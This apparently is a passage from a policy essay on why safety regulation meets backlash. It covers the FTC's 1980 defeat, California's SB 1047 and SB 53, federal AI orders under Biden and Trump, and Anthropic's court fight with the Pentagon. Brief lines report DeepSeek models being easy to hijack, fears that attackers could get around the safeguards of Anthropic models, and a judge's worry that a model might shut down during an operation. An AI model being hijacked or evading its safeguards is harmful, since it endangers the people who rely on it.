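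Suitts reported in *Federal Trade Commission* (1980) that conservative Southern Democrats were prominent among the bill's supporters. Elliott Levitas of Georgia sponsored the House's veto provision and called its passage an end to "government by bureaucratic fiat". But the South didn't have 160 seats in the House, so Democrats from other regions must have voted for the bill too. The Senate's 74–15 vote in May is weaker evidence of hostility to the FTC, because the agency's supporters could vote for the compromise to save it.

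Some Republicans defended the FTC. Bob Packwood of Oregon and the Democrat Warren Magnuson co-sponsored the failed amendment to keep the children's proposal alive. When Ford and another Democrat, Howard Cannon, announced the final compromise at the White House, Packwood pushed his way to the microphone and said the bill would produce "a generation of kids with rotten teeth and cancerous lungs".

The fight was still partly ideological. Pertschuk blamed his defeat partly on more conservative members replacing liberal Democrats on the Commerce Committee. In 1980 each party had both liberals and conservatives, so an ideological fight could cross party lines. The parties have since sorted by ideology, and the same proposal would probably split Congress by party today.

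Critics also accused the agency of listening only to its own side. The FTC paid some outside groups to take part in its proceedings. *Kept Critics* (1981), published in Reason, reported that supporters of more regulation received 95% of that money between November 1978 and May 1979. Reason is a libertarian magazine, and the payments were for groups that could not otherwise afford to take part, while businesses usually could. Even so, Congress cut the fund in the 1980 act and reserved a quarter of it for businesses that a proposed rule would cover. These changes are the closest the case comes to a penalty for seeming ideologically one-sided, and they were a small part of what the FTC lost.

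### Experts, parties and money

The case is better described as a backlash against technocratic regulation, meaning rules that mainly experts and agencies design and run, with little public mobilisation behind them. Unlike a partisan backlash, in which people reject a policy because the other party supports it, this kind draws people from either party who think officials are making a decision that belongs to ordinary people or their representatives. The Post made that complaint on behalf of parents, and Levitas on behalf of Congress.

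A simpler explanation is that industry bought the result. Pertschuk came close to saying this, and much of the act supports him. Congress also protected insurers from FTC studies and stopped the agency from cancelling trademarks that had become ordinary words, as it had tried to do with Formica, and neither measure had anything to do with nannying. But business influence went well beyond money. John Danforth, the Republican who worked with Ford on the Senate bill, said he heard complaints about the FTC at every Kiwanis or Rotary lunch in Missouri.

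But lobbying doesn't explain why the Post turned on the proposal so early, even given that its owner also had television stations. Nor does it explain why even Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine who was defending the FTC's powers, was unconvinced by the ban. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1980), he condemned the bill as a set of favours to special interests, but said he was "not at all persuaded" that the government should ban advertising to children.

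The law professor Ernest Gellhorn noted at the time that other consumer agencies had angered business and survived. In *The Wages of Zealotry*, he blamed the children's proposal, which nearly every critic of the FTC mentioned, for turning ordinary discontent into an all-out attack. He also thought the proposal was confused and badly prepared. Although Gellhorn was a critic and Pertschuk was defending his own record, both describe it as the point where the agency lost control of the argument.

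The FTC's funeral rule, which required funeral homes to disclose their prices and forbade them to mislead customers, is a useful comparison. The House voted about two to one to kill it, but Congress let a narrower version go ahead. Older people wrote to Congress in the rule's defence, and the conservative Heritage Foundation approved of it. Funeral directors were also less powerful than broadcasters, and the US Chamber of Commerce did not help them. The rule's survival could therefore be explained by either its political support or the weakness of its opponents.

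The repeal of the seat-belt interlock rule makes it easier to separate public anger from industry lobbying. Federal regulators required most new cars of the 1974 model year to have a device that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could be enough to stop the car from starting. Drivers were furious, and in October 1974 a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, Gerald Ford, banned the requirement. The Ford Motor Company had promoted the interlock as an alternative to airbags, so we don't need an industry campaign to explain the repeal. Voters of both parties can turn against an expert safety rule without industry prompting when it annoys them every day.

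The children's advertising rule never took effect, so families never experienced it. Pertschuk thought his side had lost the public argument "at least in Washington", and there is little sign that parents revolted against the proposal. The charge of paternalism probably made it hard to defend, and industry used its money and contacts to exploit that weakness and win a law that went far beyond children's advertising. As with cap-and-trade, supporters lacked organised public support when they needed it, since the FTC's coalition first came together in October 1979, after many House members had committed themselves.

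Recruiting Republicans would not have answered the Post's objection, because a bipartisan panel of experts would still have been overruling parents. AI safety efforts could face the same problem if a law appears to let a few specialists decide what everyone else may use. The FTC later had more success with the National Do Not Call Registry of 2003, which left the choice to individuals by restricting calls only to people who had signed up. Schwartz and Hrdy (2004) rank the registry with the children's proposal among the agency's boldest efforts. Telemarketers fought it, but when a court ruled that the FTC lacked the authority to run it, Congress supplied that authority within days.

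## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to prevent the most powerful AI systems from causing catastrophes. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill on the same subject. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both, and Democrats held large majorities in the legislature throughout. This makes the two bills easier to compare than the ozone treaty and cap-and-trade. When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, opponents of AI regulation had already begun using "effective altruism" as an insult.

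### How effective altruism became a political label

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought EA to Washington's attention in October 2023. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created. The first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million. Fellows worked for two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

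The critics Politico quoted were concerned about the fellows' priorities and backers, not about whether they were left-wing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. She also thought a licensing system for advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial ties to Open Philanthropy or its main donor. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. Horizon replied that it did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes, but had also welcomed ideological diversity.

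Other outlets repeated the story with their own slant. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation described it as backed by a "left-wing billionaire", although Politico had not mentioned the donors' politics. The label was still in use in 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered the same fellowships.

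A longer Politico feature, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, followed around the end of 2023. In it, one biosecurity researcher called EA a "cult", and another called its spread through Washington "an epic infiltration". Cory Booker, a Black Democratic senator, said the field did not often "select for diversity" and that he was more concerned about AI already in use. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, wondered why tech-funded groups never asked him to regulate facial recognition. EA's main defender in the article was Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, who dismissed the critics' cause as "'woke' politics".

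Some Democrats saw EA as a group of privileged technologists, while some conservatives saw it as a source of left-wing money. The EA label made AI safety look like a strange faction to people in both parties, which is a different problem from looking like a Democratic cause. It also lost the field some allies. Roel Dobbe, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, told Politico that he no longer described his work as AI safety because the term was "tainted".

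The label reached a much larger audience when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. The board agreed to reinstate him four days later. In between, Roberts (2023) noted in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* that at least two directors had ties to effective altruism (EA), and quoted the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase on a possible "EA, decel, AI safety coup". ("Decel" is short for decelerationist, someone who wants to slow technology down.) Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in The Information. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute made a similar argument in *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*. Semafor joked that EA's followers were "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Lovely questioned that verdict in *Is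 Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*.

Later evidence mostly contradicts the story of a coup over AI safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the board had lost trust in Altman. According to OpenAI's published summary, the decision to fire him did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that in a 2026 trial, the former director Helen Toner blamed a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor". Ilya Sutskever, the scientist whose worries had started the process, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied being dishonest. OpenAI and the directors it forced out each had reasons to play down ideology, but these opposing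 sides gave the same basic account. The association with EA had spread before they gave it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power. It also covered models made by modifying one of these at a cost of more than $10 million.

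Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan that included tests for dangerous abilities. The developer could not have released the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or substantially help to cause a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. They also included deaths or damage on that scale caused by an AI system that, with little supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

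SB 1047 would have required developers to get an independent audit every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and for later violations 30%. A company that had spent $100 million on computing power would have risked a fine of $10 million, then $30 million, as well as damages.

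### Who took each side

Three outside groups promoted Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 as co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice. Opponents could point to a real link with EA, because Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister organisation. But Economic Security California Action campaigns on incomes and corporate power, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with a letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies, who warned of risks ranging from inequality to human extinction.

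OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an "intense lobbying campaign" by the industry, which lobbied partly because the law would have set a national standard in practice.

Some opponents attacked the beliefs behind the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a few "delusional think-tanks" were spreading an illusion of existential risk. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, argued more mildly that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected proven ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Raji had made a similar criticism of the fellows.

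Most of the detailed objections were about the bill's contents. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models and discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and change. The bill partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and making anyone who spent over $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. But if someone made a cheaper modification and used it in an attack, the original developer could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care. Other critics objected to the bill's thresholds because they considered computing power and cost poor measures of how dangerous a model is.

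The two kinds of attack are hard to separate completely. A legislator who thinks AI-built weapons are science fiction will see no benefit in the bill to weigh against its drawbacks, whoever funds the sponsors. That legislator disagrees with the advocates' beliefs about risk, and would also have disagreed with advocates of more varied politics who made the same argument.

Party loyalty poorly explains who supported the bill and who opposed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Lofgren, Ro Khanna and six other California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto it if it passed. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump for president that July, said California should probably pass it. Musk had warned about AI for years. The bill would have bound his rivals at OpenAI, but also his own company, xAI. Anthropic asked for changes and then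 said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### The votes, the polls and the veto

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) record the votes on the two bills:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First Senate vote | 32–1, May 21, 2024 | – |
| Assembly vote | 48–16, August 28, 2024 | 59–7, September 12, 2025 |
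| Final Senate vote | 30–9, August 29, 2024 | 29–8, September 13, 2025 |
| Governor's decision | Vetoed, September 29, 2024 | Signed, September 29, 2025 |

Only one senator opposed SB 1047 when the Senate first approved it in May, six months after Altman's firing, so the EA label had not damaged it there by then. By August, when nine senators opposed it, Wiener had removed some of the provisions that companies disliked. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the August amendments dropped a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They also moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026, which made the bill stricter in one respect.

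Opposition grew despite these concessions, which should have reduced it if cost were its only cause. The most likely reasons are rising attention and heavier lobbying. The lobbyists may have used the sponsors' links to EA to win over senators, and vote totals can't rule that out.

Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, were among the 48 Assembly members who voted for SB 1047. Roughly a quarter of the Assembly's Democrats did not vote for it. Most of them cast no vote, which in California is often a polite way to oppose a colleague's bill.

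The public seemed to like the bill, although poll results depended heavily on the wording of the question. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled Californians three times that summer and found support rising from 59% to 70%. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The Chamber told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, but few small start-ups could afford to train a model that the bill covered.

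In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

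In his veto message, Newsom didn't mention effective altruism or the sponsors. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". A governor who thought the advocates were cranks could easily have distanced himself from them there. But veto messages are public, and a politician might leave out both his private opinion of the advocates and his worries about offending the state's largest industry.

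### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

SB 53 replaced most of SB 1047's direct controls on AI models with a duty to be open about safety. Large developers must publicly describe how they have built national and international standards and industry best practice into their safety frameworks (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that SB 53 has neither the "kill switch" nor the outside audits of earlier proposals.

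| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anyone training a model with over 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing power | Anyone training a model with over 10^26 calculations, with the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish it and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
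| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New oversight board | Nine members | None |

A company that had spent $1 billion on computing power for one model would have faced a maximum fine of $100 million for a first violation under SB 1047, but $1 million under SB 53. SB 53's revenue threshold also addressed the complaint that the law would crush start-ups. Both bills included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which gave universities and small companies a reason to support them.

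The process also changed, so Newsom could sign a bill based on advice he had requested. After vetoing SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. He chose Li as one of its three leaders, perhaps because she had opposed the bill. The other two were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. Their report came out in 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it. He later thanked Newsom's administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". The three leaders said SB 53 moved California towards the "trust but verify" approach they had recommended.

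The coalition of advocates changed much less. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 too, and the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, who had condemned the 2024 veto on behalf of the Action Fund, worked on SB 53 for Encode. Anthropic clearly endorsed SB 53, which it had never quite done for SB 1047, while trade groups and other large companies remained opposed, according to Particle's *California Lawmakers Pass SB 53, Sending AI Transparency Bill to Newsom*.

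### What has happened to the law since

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Lima-Strong (2025) suggested in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that other states might use the law as a template. New York did so in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's.

SB 53 may not survive, because federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. It has also not yet been through a change of governor, which will come when Newsom's term ends in January 2027. Wiener, who ran for Pelosi's seat in Congress in 2026, may not be in the state legislature to defend it.

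### How much a broader image helped

The change in content probably explains most of the difference between the veto and the signature. SB 53 left out the ban on risky releases, the audits and nearly all of the potential financial penalties, which companies had fought hardest. The main sponsors were the same, but the Assembly's no votes fell from 16 to 7, as we would expect if legislators were reacting to the bill's burden on companies. The Senate result hardly changed, but SB 1047 had already passed there easily before Newsom vetoed it.

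Newsom's stated reasons don't fully explain his change of mind. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only models above a fixed amount of computing power, so it misses small but dangerous ones. Both bills also apply regardless of whether anyone uses a model for critical decisions. Either the experts persuaded Newsom that these problems mattered less in a law that only required transparency, or other concerns, such as the industry's opposition, had mattered more to him in 2024.

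Events outside the bill also helped SB 53. Newsom wrote in 2024 that California might need to act alone if Congress did nothing. By September 2025 Congress had still not passed an AI safety law, and the governor's office cited this as a reason to sign. Trump was also president by then, so Newsom, a Democrat, could present the law as California doing what Washington would not. If this influenced him, a partisan contrast helped SB 53 become law.

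The expert group is the best evidence that image mattered. Critics could not easily dismiss its leaders, who were well-known academics and a former judge, as part of an EA network, and the group gave Newsom an answer to Democrats who had called SB 1047 unscientific. This fits the experiments in which experts with no obvious party persuaded people without polarising them. But Li had opposed SB 1047 because of its provisions, and she supported the direction of SB 53 after the ones she opposed were gone. Her endorsement resulted partly from the weaker content, so it can't count as a separate and equally important cause.

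Measuring the effect of image alone would require knowing whether Newsom would have signed SB 1047 with the expert group's support, or SB 53 in 2024 with only the original sponsors behind it. He would probably still have vetoed SB 1047, while SB 53 would have had a good chance because it required little of companies. Broader support may have made it easier for Newsom to sign SB 53, but there is little sign that it could have saved SB 1047, the stronger bill.

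## Federal AI policy from Biden to Trump, and the dispute with Anthropic

Federal policy shows what can happen to an AI safety measure when the other party takes over. The California fights over SB 1047 and SB 53 can't show this because Democrats held power there throughout. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Less than a year and a half later, Trump signed his own order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models before release.

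### What Biden ordered and Trump revoked

The strictest requirement in Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied to companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold that SB 1047 later used. These companies had to tell the government how they protected a model from theft and what their safety tests had found, but no model had to pass a test before release. According to Defense One (2024), the legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence.

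Much of the order dealt with other subjects. Time listed civil rights, privacy, competition and public services among the order's aims. By July 2024 it had led to safeguards for the government's use of AI in areas such as benefits, and to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes.

In a single sentence at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech (Lovelace, 2024). Republicans repeated the pledge to cancel the order in their 2024 platform, where they called it "dangerous" and said it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology" (Fortune, 2024). In its place they offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

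When Republicans objected to left-wing ideas in Biden's order, they probably meant its civil rights measures rather than its tests for dangerous abilities. The parties had argued about discrimination and online speech for years. This fits the finding by Jacobson and colleagues that AI divides the parties when it becomes part of an existing dispute. An order limited to security would have given Republicans less to attack, but it would also have left out things many Democrats wanted.

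Republicans had other objections too. Critics thought Biden's order was too strict and could make the US lose its lead over China, according to the Washington Examiner. In *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the Republican platform a backlash against Biden's attempt to "make AI laws by executive decree". Trump later relied heavily on executive orders himself, including one against state AI laws, so dislike of making policy this way can't have been his main reason for opposing Biden's order.

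Biden's name clearly mattered to some extent. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* gives the clause that revoked the AI order as 2(ggg), the 59th item on a list of Biden's measures. Trump was revoking his predecessor's policies in bulk, but he left Biden's order on building AI data centres in place for another six months and then replaced it with his own. Evidently, he objected less to a Democratic measure when it helped the industry expand.

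Three days after the repeal, Trump ordered a review of every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen that work. The requirement to report safety tests had lasted less than 15 months. A new president can easily cancel any executive order, so the requirement was lost partly because Congress had not made it law.

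### Testing under a new name

The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute within days of Biden's order. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. Its name became awkward in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that established companies sometimes ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from competitors, and he promised to keep American AI free from ideological bias.

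In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Britain's Labour government had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier, so the idea was not only a Republican one.

The centre kept working with AI companies under voluntary agreements. Lutnick told it to focus on risks it could demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign systems. That September it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them much easier to hijack than American ones.

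In July 2025 Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directed agencies to buy only language models that aim at truth and avoid ideological slant. It singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as the threat. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for the renamed centre to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. Pursuing both at once suggests that the White House saw "woke AI" and tests for dangerous abilities as separate subjects.

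| Policy under Biden | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|
| Developers must report safety tests to the government | Ended in January 2025 |
| A federal institute tests models by agreement with developers | Continued under a new name, with a focus on national security |
| Agencies must follow safeguards when they use AI in high-risk decisions | Replaced in April 2025 by new guidance that still required testing before use |
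| Agencies should guard against discrimination by AI | Gave way to a demand for "ideological neutrality" in the models agencies buy |

The testing that survived fits both the explanation based on image and the one based on industry's interests, because it had little to do with existing partisan disputes, was voluntary, and put little burden on companies. The reporting duty is the most useful case for telling the two explanations apart, because it was dropped even though it concerned security and had no connection with race or gender. Trump could have reissued it alone under his own name but did not, so it was probably dropped mainly because it was compulsory.

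### The order of June 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and a project to use it for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. The company briefed several government agencies before letting outsiders use the model. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease et al., 2026) links Trump's change of policy to reports that the latest models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale.

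Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, but he called off the signing after technology executives had already gathered at the White House. He worried that the policy could "dull America's technological edge", as O'Brien (2026) puts it in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. Mitchell (2026) adds in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly taken calls from industry leaders and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former chief AI adviser. On June 2 he signed a weaker version in private. It cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

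| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' participation | Compulsory for the largest models | Voluntary |
| What the government receives | Results of the company's own safety tests | Access to the model, up to 30 days before release |
| Who sets the tests | Mostly the company, with federal guidelines to come | The National Security Agency, with classified benchmarks |
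| Main subjects | Security, civil rights, privacy, competition and public services | Security, especially cyberattacks, and innovation |
| Licence needed to release a model | No | No |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), described it as his administration's first direct involvement in evaluating advanced models before release, although the renamed centre was already testing models by agreement. The order added a role for the intelligence agencies and a fixed review period. The Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body, were among the agencies that had 60 days to carry out its instructions (Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026)).

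Something like Biden's policy returned in a voluntary form. Biden's name was gone by January 2025, but the hacking abilities that alarmed officials came to light only in the spring of 2026. During the fifteen months in between, Trump could have started his own review scheme without giving Biden any credit, but he waited until this evidence appeared. Removing the Democratic label was therefore not enough to revive the policy, though it may have been necessary, since a Republican president might have found it harder to expand a scheme that carried Biden's name.

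The dispute in May fits less well with the claim that AI safety loses support because of its partisan image. It showed that AI companies and their allies can weaken a safety measure without calling it left-wing. The draft came from Trump's White House and had no Democratic sponsor, but the argument about competitiveness still delayed it and cut the review period by two-thirds.

The White House was still careful about how it described the policy, and posted a denial that it was conducting oversight of AI models. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) quotes the denial and describes the order as the administration's most comprehensive step on AI governance. The Commerce Department had gone further with Anthropic. According to 杨's article on a Chinese financial news site, *美商务部长称Anthropic已化解与政府分歧*, the department put export controls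 on the company's Mythos and Fable models because it feared that attackers could get around their safeguards, then lifted the controls in late June. Biden's order had not placed comparable restrictions on any company's model.

### Sacks's accusations

Anthropic is the AI company most closely associated with safety, and several of its founders and early investors had ties to EA. In October 2025 Sacks, then still at the White House, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was exaggerating AI's dangers to win rules that would burden its smaller competitors. He also blamed the company for a wave of state AI bills and said it wanted to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states such as California.

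Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a reply a week later. He denied that the company was hostile to the administration and pointed to its Pentagon contract and its praise for much of the AI Action Plan. He wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because the law spared smaller companies. He argued that AI should be a matter of policy rather than party politics.

The charge of regulatory capture doesn't depend on ideology. Raji, the Berkeley researcher, made a similar argument about licensing and the same company in 2023, from a very different political position. Amodei's point about smaller companies partly answers the charge. The charge of "woke AI" was weaker because SB 53 is about catastrophic risks and contains nothing on race or gender, though it could still persuade Republicans who had never read the law.

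### Two limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing on emails and sworn statements. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Claude's terms of use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, which could kill without human control.

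That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but would not let a supplier veto military decisions. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. These threats don't fit together well, because they treat the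 company as both essential and a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", mocked its "defective altruism", and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He then formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a category Congress had created with sabotage by adversaries in mind.

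The dispute is the clearest case of senior officials using EA and left-wing politics as grounds for attacking an organisation concerned with AI safety. But the same administration had signed the $200 million agreement seven months earlier despite Anthropic's image, and talks had continued after Sacks's accusations. Anthropic's refusal set off the crisis, and any company that refused would probably have lost the contract, whatever its politics.

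Anthropic's image is more likely to have affected the size of the punishment. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another, and Hegseth had said he had other suppliers. Instead, Trump banned Anthropic from the whole government, and Hegseth tried to cut it off from private companies that also worked for the military. The best comparison would be a company with a different image that insisted on the same limits. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and the two had allegedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called that layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. If he was right, OpenAI had given the Pentagon what Anthropic refused to give. Otherwise, the Pentagon had treated two similar positions very differently.

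### The Pentagon's reasons

The administration had a serious argument about control, since an army that builds its plans around software needs to know the supplier won't withhold it during a war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had wanted the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology in an operation, though Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

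Michael set out the case in a four-page memo, writing that the risk had grown because of Anthropic's contract terms, the approval role it had claimed, its questions about the operation, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". None of these reasons concerned EA or left-wing politics. Officials may have left ideology out because it would have looked bad in court, or the dispute may have been over control, with the ideological language in the posts used for political effect.

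Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the argument without the insults. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. Conservatives could hold this view about any company, and some liberals might share it if a defence contractor tried to overrule a president they supported.

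Trump's wider AI policy also had reasons unrelated to the politics of safety advocates. He thought rules would slow American companies and benefit China, and he applied that reasoning to his own draft order in May.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government no longer argued that Anthropic could access models it had already delivered, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by seeking to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal designation,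 to say they were "very close" to a deal.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way, two to one, on the designation under the other law. The majority thought it reasonable to exclude a supplier with such limits and rejected the retaliation claim (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. At the hearing in May, he had said that the military would soon need newer models, which would behave differently from the ones it had tested (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

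Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the majority, are both Trump appointees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Karen Henderson, who dissented, was appointed by another Republican, George H. W. Bush. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

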